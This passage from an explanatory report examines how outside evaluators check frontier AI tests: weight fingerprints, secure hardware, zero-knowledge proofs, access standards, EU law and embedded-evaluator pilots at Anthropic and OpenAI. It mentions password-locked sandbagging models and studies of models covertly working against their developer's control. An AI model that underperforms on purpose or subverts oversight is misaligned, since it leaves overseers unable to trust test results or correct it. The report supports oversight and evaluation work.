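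Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct count was therefore 15 employees who had put the chance below 50% and one who had not answered. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it couldn't check because it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied substantially on its own test results and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it made no redactions. Readers of Anthropic's original report could not have found the error in its account of the survey, because the error was visible only in correspondence about individual answers. METR expected the company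 to correct that account and prepared an updated review without the criticism.

### Fingerprints of the weights

An evaluator who relies on an attestation has to trust whoever made it. A cryptographic hash function offers stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether two models are identical. It turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

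Computing a fingerprint takes little time, even for a very large model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. One process reading a gigabyte per second would finish in about 33 minutes, and a developer could shorten that by dividing the work among many machines.

(10¹² × 2) ÷ 10⁹ = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

The developer would give the evaluator a fingerprint of the model's weights at the time of the test and publish another at release. The two would match only if the weights were identical. The developer could also fingerprint the system prompt and the filter settings. Anyone can calculate the second fingerprint of an open-weight model from the downloaded file, so under this scheme readers could have confirmed at once that the Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena was not the one Meta released.

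With a closed model, the evaluator never sees the file of model weights. The developer could supply the fingerprint of one model and run the test on another, so the fingerprint is still a statement by the developer, though a precise one that a later inspector could check. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because storing the weights less precisely changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

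### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can link the fingerprint to the answers. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs that fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. If the software then fingerprints the weights and signs each answer, an evaluator who cannot see the weights can still check which ones produced the answers.

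Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, supports this. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protection slowed language models on Nvidia's chips by less than 7% for most typical queries, and by almost nothing for larger models. The models they tested were much smaller than today's leading ones, which run across many chips at once. For a frontier developer, the slowdown would probably be a smaller burden than adapting its software and letting somebody inspect it. Without an inspection, a program with a valid signature might still, for example, send some prompts to a different model.

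The evaluator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the building. *TEE.fail* (2025) described an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. With some of those keys, an attacker could also make an Nvidia chip appear to be running in its protected mode when it was not. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer with its own data centre has. An independent cloud company could run the test instead, but the developer would have to let a copy of its weights leave its premises.

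### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights while keeping them secret. For each answer, it then proves that those weights produced the answer from the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator can check the proof without trusting the developer or a chip manufacturer.

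However, the proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. At zkLLM's speed, proving an attempt that used all of them would take more than five months, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

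32,000,000 ÷ 2,048 = 15,625 passes

15,625 × 15 minutes ≈ 163 days

Faster methods and more processors would shorten proving time, but METR's suite has 170 tasks, so proving a whole evaluation of a frontier model remains impractical. Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The developer would commit to all the model's answers, and the evaluator would then choose some at random for proof. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

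1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Spot checks are much less likely to catch a developer that replaces only two or three answers, though that may be enough to move a score below a threshold. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the developer could also run the same prompt several times and submit the weakest answer, with a valid proof that its model wrote it. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to supply the random numbers the model uses to choose its words.

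### The right weights with the wrong score

Even a perfect proof of which weights are being tested does not show how well the evaluation elicits the model's abilities, because a weak scaffold can still lower its score. Nor does it rule out that the developer tuned the model to the test. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' experiment had the same weights with and without the secret password, so an evaluator who lacked the password would have received wrong answers along with valid proofs that they came from those weights.

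To rule out tuning to the test, the developer would have to prove how it trained the model. It could fingerprint its data and checkpoints during training, then let an auditor repeat randomly chosen stretches and compare the results. This would show whether the recorded data produced the model, but the auditor would need a lot of computing power and access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Somebody would also have to read the data and decide whether it resembled the test too closely, which cryptography can't do.

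Evaluators therefore still have to ask about training and elicitation. A fingerprint can make the answers more useful by identifying which model they describe. If the developer had to include one with its completed checklist, the evaluator would know that the answers needed updating if the released model's fingerprint differed.

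## Access standards, legal powers and evaluators inside the company

An evaluator can ask for the final checkpoint, a better scaffold, raw traces and a signed account of the training, but the developer can refuse any of these requests. Evaluators ran into this problem early, when the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its launch in 2023. The center said a reliable judgement would require tests on the final version and permission to fine-tune the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes that statement and one from METR, which said it had joined only informal pilots and wanted formal commitments on access.

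By late 2026, evaluators could cite several written standards and a few laws, and METR had staff working inside Anthropic. Developers' obligations differ considerably across these arrangements.

### What the standards fix

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. One condition, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To report how often a product refuses harmful requests, an evaluator would need access to the product's real filters. To report that a model has no hidden abilities, it would probably need to train the model. A developer and an evaluator may still disagree about how much access is sufficient for a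 given question.

AEF-1 may be more useful as a format for disclosure. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce promises to use the standard to document the conditions of its work. If other evaluators do the same, readers can see which of two similar conclusions rests on better access.

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and the code does not specify what an evaluator would receive under each. For time, it describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

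Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap, and match each to one of the code's three phrases:

- At AL1, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs, which is called black-box access, and receive minimal information about the model. The paper treats this as current best practice and thinks it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as its activations or next-token probabilities. This is grey-box access. They receive substantial information as well. The paper calls this the state of the art and suggests it for large jumps in capability.
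- At AL3, they have white-box access, which means they can examine all of the model's internals and fine-tune it, and they receive comprehensive information. This is the "more innovative" level, for step changes in capability or for releases that depend on the result.

The matching is the researchers' interpretation of the code, and they expect the standards to change. The levels also don't correspond neatly to the ways an evaluation can go wrong. METR had raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by these definitions its access to the model was still black-box. That access helped METR a great deal, so evaluations at the same low level can differ greatly. Taylor and colleagues' best method for recovering a hidden ability was to train the model on examples from the test. An evaluator with grey-box access could study the model's activations and still not be allowed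 to try this method.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, rather than by how much access the auditors had. The paper puts the best current practice at AAL-1 and recommends that level as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. An evaluator could therefore have a model's weights and still be far from AAL-4, for instance because it had to take the company's word for which models the company's staff were using.

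The paper also proposes that findings come with explicit assumptions and expire when these no longer hold. A conclusion about one checkpoint would then lapse when the developer replaced that checkpoint, unless someone had compared the old one with the new one. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce and would get more work if companies adopted its recommendations, but they also know better than most people what evaluators lack.

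An evaluator could cite OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 when asking for a better scaffold, but the playbook is only guidance and gives nobody a right to one. In September the company named four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives developers time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak that attackers could copy, but less so for a finding that evaluators never saw the final checkpoint, because publishing that finding would not help anyone attack the model.

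### Who can compel a developer

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes the large language models discussed here. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

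Fines of that size could deter a developer from lying. If a lie saves $50 million and has a 10% chance of discovery, a fine of $500 million is needed to deter it. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would exceed that.

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The fine might be much smaller, and it would apply to a false answer given to the Commission, not to one given to METR. A nonprofit gains access under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints it. The Commission can use Article 92 when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission doesn't have to test every model before release.

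The EU AI Act binds developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Those that did so before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements another way. The act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the European Commission's powers extend to a model that a company uses only internally.

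The governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, which had been endorsed by AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the main author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says deep access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation. NPR reported in September, after the signing, that no law yet required developers to submit to outside tests, so any such duty in SB 315 had probably not taken effect by then.

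An early draft of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and is mainly about their conduct. If a developer refused to give an evaluator a version of its model with the safeguards off, neither proposal would help the evaluator, except that a certifier under the SB 813 draft could refuse to certify the model.

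States can also go to court after something has gone wrong, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and records, which could help settle whether a bad evaluation resulted from distortion, neglect or constraint, but this happens long after the release.

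The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has said that under the accord it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. If OpenAI gave an assessor too little access, the assessor could complain publicly but could not go to a court or regulator to enforce the promise.

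### METR's staff at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Some severe risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo had an interest in the argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But it is hard to see how an outsider with only API access could find out whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents.

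That month Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. CNA reported on 15 October that under Anthropic's first arrangement, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Comparing METR's access with an internal team's is more useful than listing the systems METR may enter. If Anthropic's risk staff can query an unreleased checkpoint or use a new scaffold, METR should be able to do so too, and a refusal would be easy to describe. But if the staff who are best at getting results out of the model work in another team, the risk staff may not have that team's tools, and then METR wouldn't either.

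METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, it may struggle to compare a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in ordinary use. Legal privilege protects confidential advice from lawyers, which could include parts of an incident investigation. Excluding architecture matters most for reasoning traces, because METR relied partly on architectural details in its *Frontier Risk Report* to judge whether monitoring the traces would work. If METR needs a particular fact from these areas, it has to rely on Anthropic to share it, which Anthropic has said it would generally seek to do.

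Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover, so readers can learn that METR disagrees with a redaction even if they never see the evidence.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third, which METR has, offers similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio decided it had seen too little to support a conclusion, it would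 need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table shows the main terms, with a dash where the developer and evaluator have not announced a length.

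| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
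| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | A handful of models with raw traces, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks, from early December |
| Goodfire | Debugging and monitoring of training runs | Model internals | – |

The pilots give outsiders rare access to evidence about training. Apollo will examine four claims, the first being that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control. To check it, Apollo can use code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning, including the rewards and the available reasoning traces, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. If a model behaves well in Apollo's tests, Apollo could look for similar scenarios in the training data and use earlier checkpoints to see when the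 good behaviour appeared. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to rely on what OpenAI told it for much of this information.

Transluce will spend the first six weeks of its work checking how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, partly by running some of its own evaluations on the same models. This could reveal whether OpenAI's models do well mainly on the kinds of scenarios OpenAI tends to write. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't finalised the details.

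METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work to thezvi.

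All four pilots concern alignment, safeguards or training, so they change little about ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, they would not give SecureBio a version of GPT-5.5 with weaker trained refusals.

### Statements from staff

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

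Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI might agree, or it might decline because the statement was wrong, revealed something about security or was embarrassing. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

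Apollo's rule requires the company to confirm a staff member's account before it can appear. This can be useful because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR about training pressure shows that facts can get lost inside a company. A formal statement also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But METR used staff interviews to check Anthropic's answers when it reviewed the company's sabotage report. Under Apollo's rule, such interviews are a weaker check when a staff member and the company disagree, because the company can decline to confirm the staff member's account.

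OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn that an engineer had a concern about the company, and possibly what it was, before the engineer could discuss it with the evaluators.

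The rule came shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful with outsiders. A list of approved staff may help those on it, since they know the company has allowed them to talk, but it doesn't help anyone else.

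### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics of the November pilots say OpenAI has not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. According to thezvi, none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

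Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI controlled the research teams and their contacts and set different terms for each evaluator. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

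OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord, a claim thezvi found plausible.

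The pilots can satisfy the accord and still fall short of the pledge. An employee studying alignment at OpenAI can presumably ask a colleague a question without prior approval and read the team's messages. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has an incentive to present its own project favorably. OpenAI's reply is mostly about later phases, so the pledge is unmet for now but could still be kept.

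The evaluators can describe these limits. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly if the redactions made a meaningful difference. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's similar rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, had concluded from the dismissals that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. These terms loosen that control a little, because readers can at least learn that an evaluator was unable to find out what happened.

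Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not know if the internal model deceived users far more often than the released ones.

### Leaks, security and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit what embedded evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Embedding increases this risk, and METR is now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Evaluators may most need the same details that would most help a rival, such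 as how a company rewards good reasoning.

Other industries routinely handle similar problems. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, access limited to the files a person's role requires, logs of who opened what, document rooms on company premises and background checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the most restricted of which keeps information from most METR staff.

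These safeguards make a blanket refusal on security grounds hard to justify. For example, a developer worried about a leak of its training data could let an evaluator search the data on a company machine, with no way to copy it. But logs that protect the developer's secrets can also show the developer which files the evaluator found interesting and which tests it is planning. The developer could then prepare its answers, much as Meta did when it tracked the searches of Japanese regulators.

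Evaluators can also keep their test prompts secret from developers. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers thought this would matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by governments. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, also keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. An embedded evaluator who runs new tests on the developer's devices may give up this protection, so it would be better to run at least some of those tests under an arrangement like Google's.

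Staff time is a problem for both sides. A developer has to prepare secure devices, explain its systems and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee as a liaison and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. OpenAI made separate agreements with four evaluators, which must have taken some time that a common standard would save.

Evaluators need time to use what they are given. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Apollo's six researchers will have about 500 person-days at OpenAI if they all work full-time for four months.

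3 × 6 = 18

6 × 17 weeks × 5 days = 510

Transluce's six weeks contain 30 weekdays before subtracting any holidays, which is also more than the 20 in the EU code. Neither evaluator has to finish before a particular release, so a late checkpoint or a faulty task need not ruin the assessment.

### A closer relationship

Embedded evaluators can look at some of the records behind a developer's statements, so they depend on those statements less than outsiders do. In other ways they depend on the developer more. OpenAI provides Transluce with devices, workspace and computing power, decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and can reject members of its team. OpenAI may screen team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a researcher who had criticised the company might wonder how it would apply them.

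Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which organisations to let in, a concern that experts raised in CNA's report. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic will decide whether to expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after seeing how SecureBio's current review turned out. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027. METR now has more to lose if its relations with companies sour, and it has acknowledged that its need for good relations influenced what it chose to contest in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

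Money can add to the pressure. Transluce and its staff are accepting no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but a company that once discussed a sale to OpenAI is less separate from it than an outside evaluator usually is.

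*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also recommends standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government backing. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce can escalate access disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. This is more recourse than most evaluators have had, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. It would also help if evaluators had a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short after a bad finding, and if a regulator could appoint the evaluator, as the European Commission can.

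Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer could give evaluators both access and resources and still release a model over their objections. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's pilots are known to give evaluators the power to stop a release.

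The table shows how far each arrangement addresses the four ways a developer's control can distort a test. "Not specified" means that the announced terms or the rule leave the matter open. Embedding evaluators inside the company adds most to checks on tuning, because outside evaluators have had little chance to inspect training data and rewards.

| Arrangement | Tested checkpoint | Elicitation | Reasoning traces | Tuning to tests |
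|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Access sufficient for the question | Access sufficient for the question | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access | "Appropriate" resources, 20 business days for most tests | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs only, possibly with safeguards off | Prompts and scaffolds | Sometimes | Minimal information |
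| AL2 | Some model internals | As AL1, with evidence from internals | Sometimes | Substantial information |
| AL3 | All model internals | Evaluator can also train the model | Evaluator can generate them | Comprehensive information |
| European Commission's powers | Models on the EU market | Commission or its experts run the tests | Not specified, but the Commission can ask | Can demand information about training |
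| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Roughly what those teams can use | Roughly what those teams can read, without architecture | Roughly what those teams can see |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and intermediate checkpoints | Own tests, with tools and computing power supplied | Available traces from training | Relevant training data and rewards |
| METR at OpenAI | Relevant checkpoints from one training run | Own experiments within agreed resources | Not specified | Training and test transcripts from that run |
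| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with no publication on internal-only ones | Some of its own tools and tests | Raw traces | Selected OpenAI tests and past training transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Not specified | Not specified | Analysis of model internals during training |
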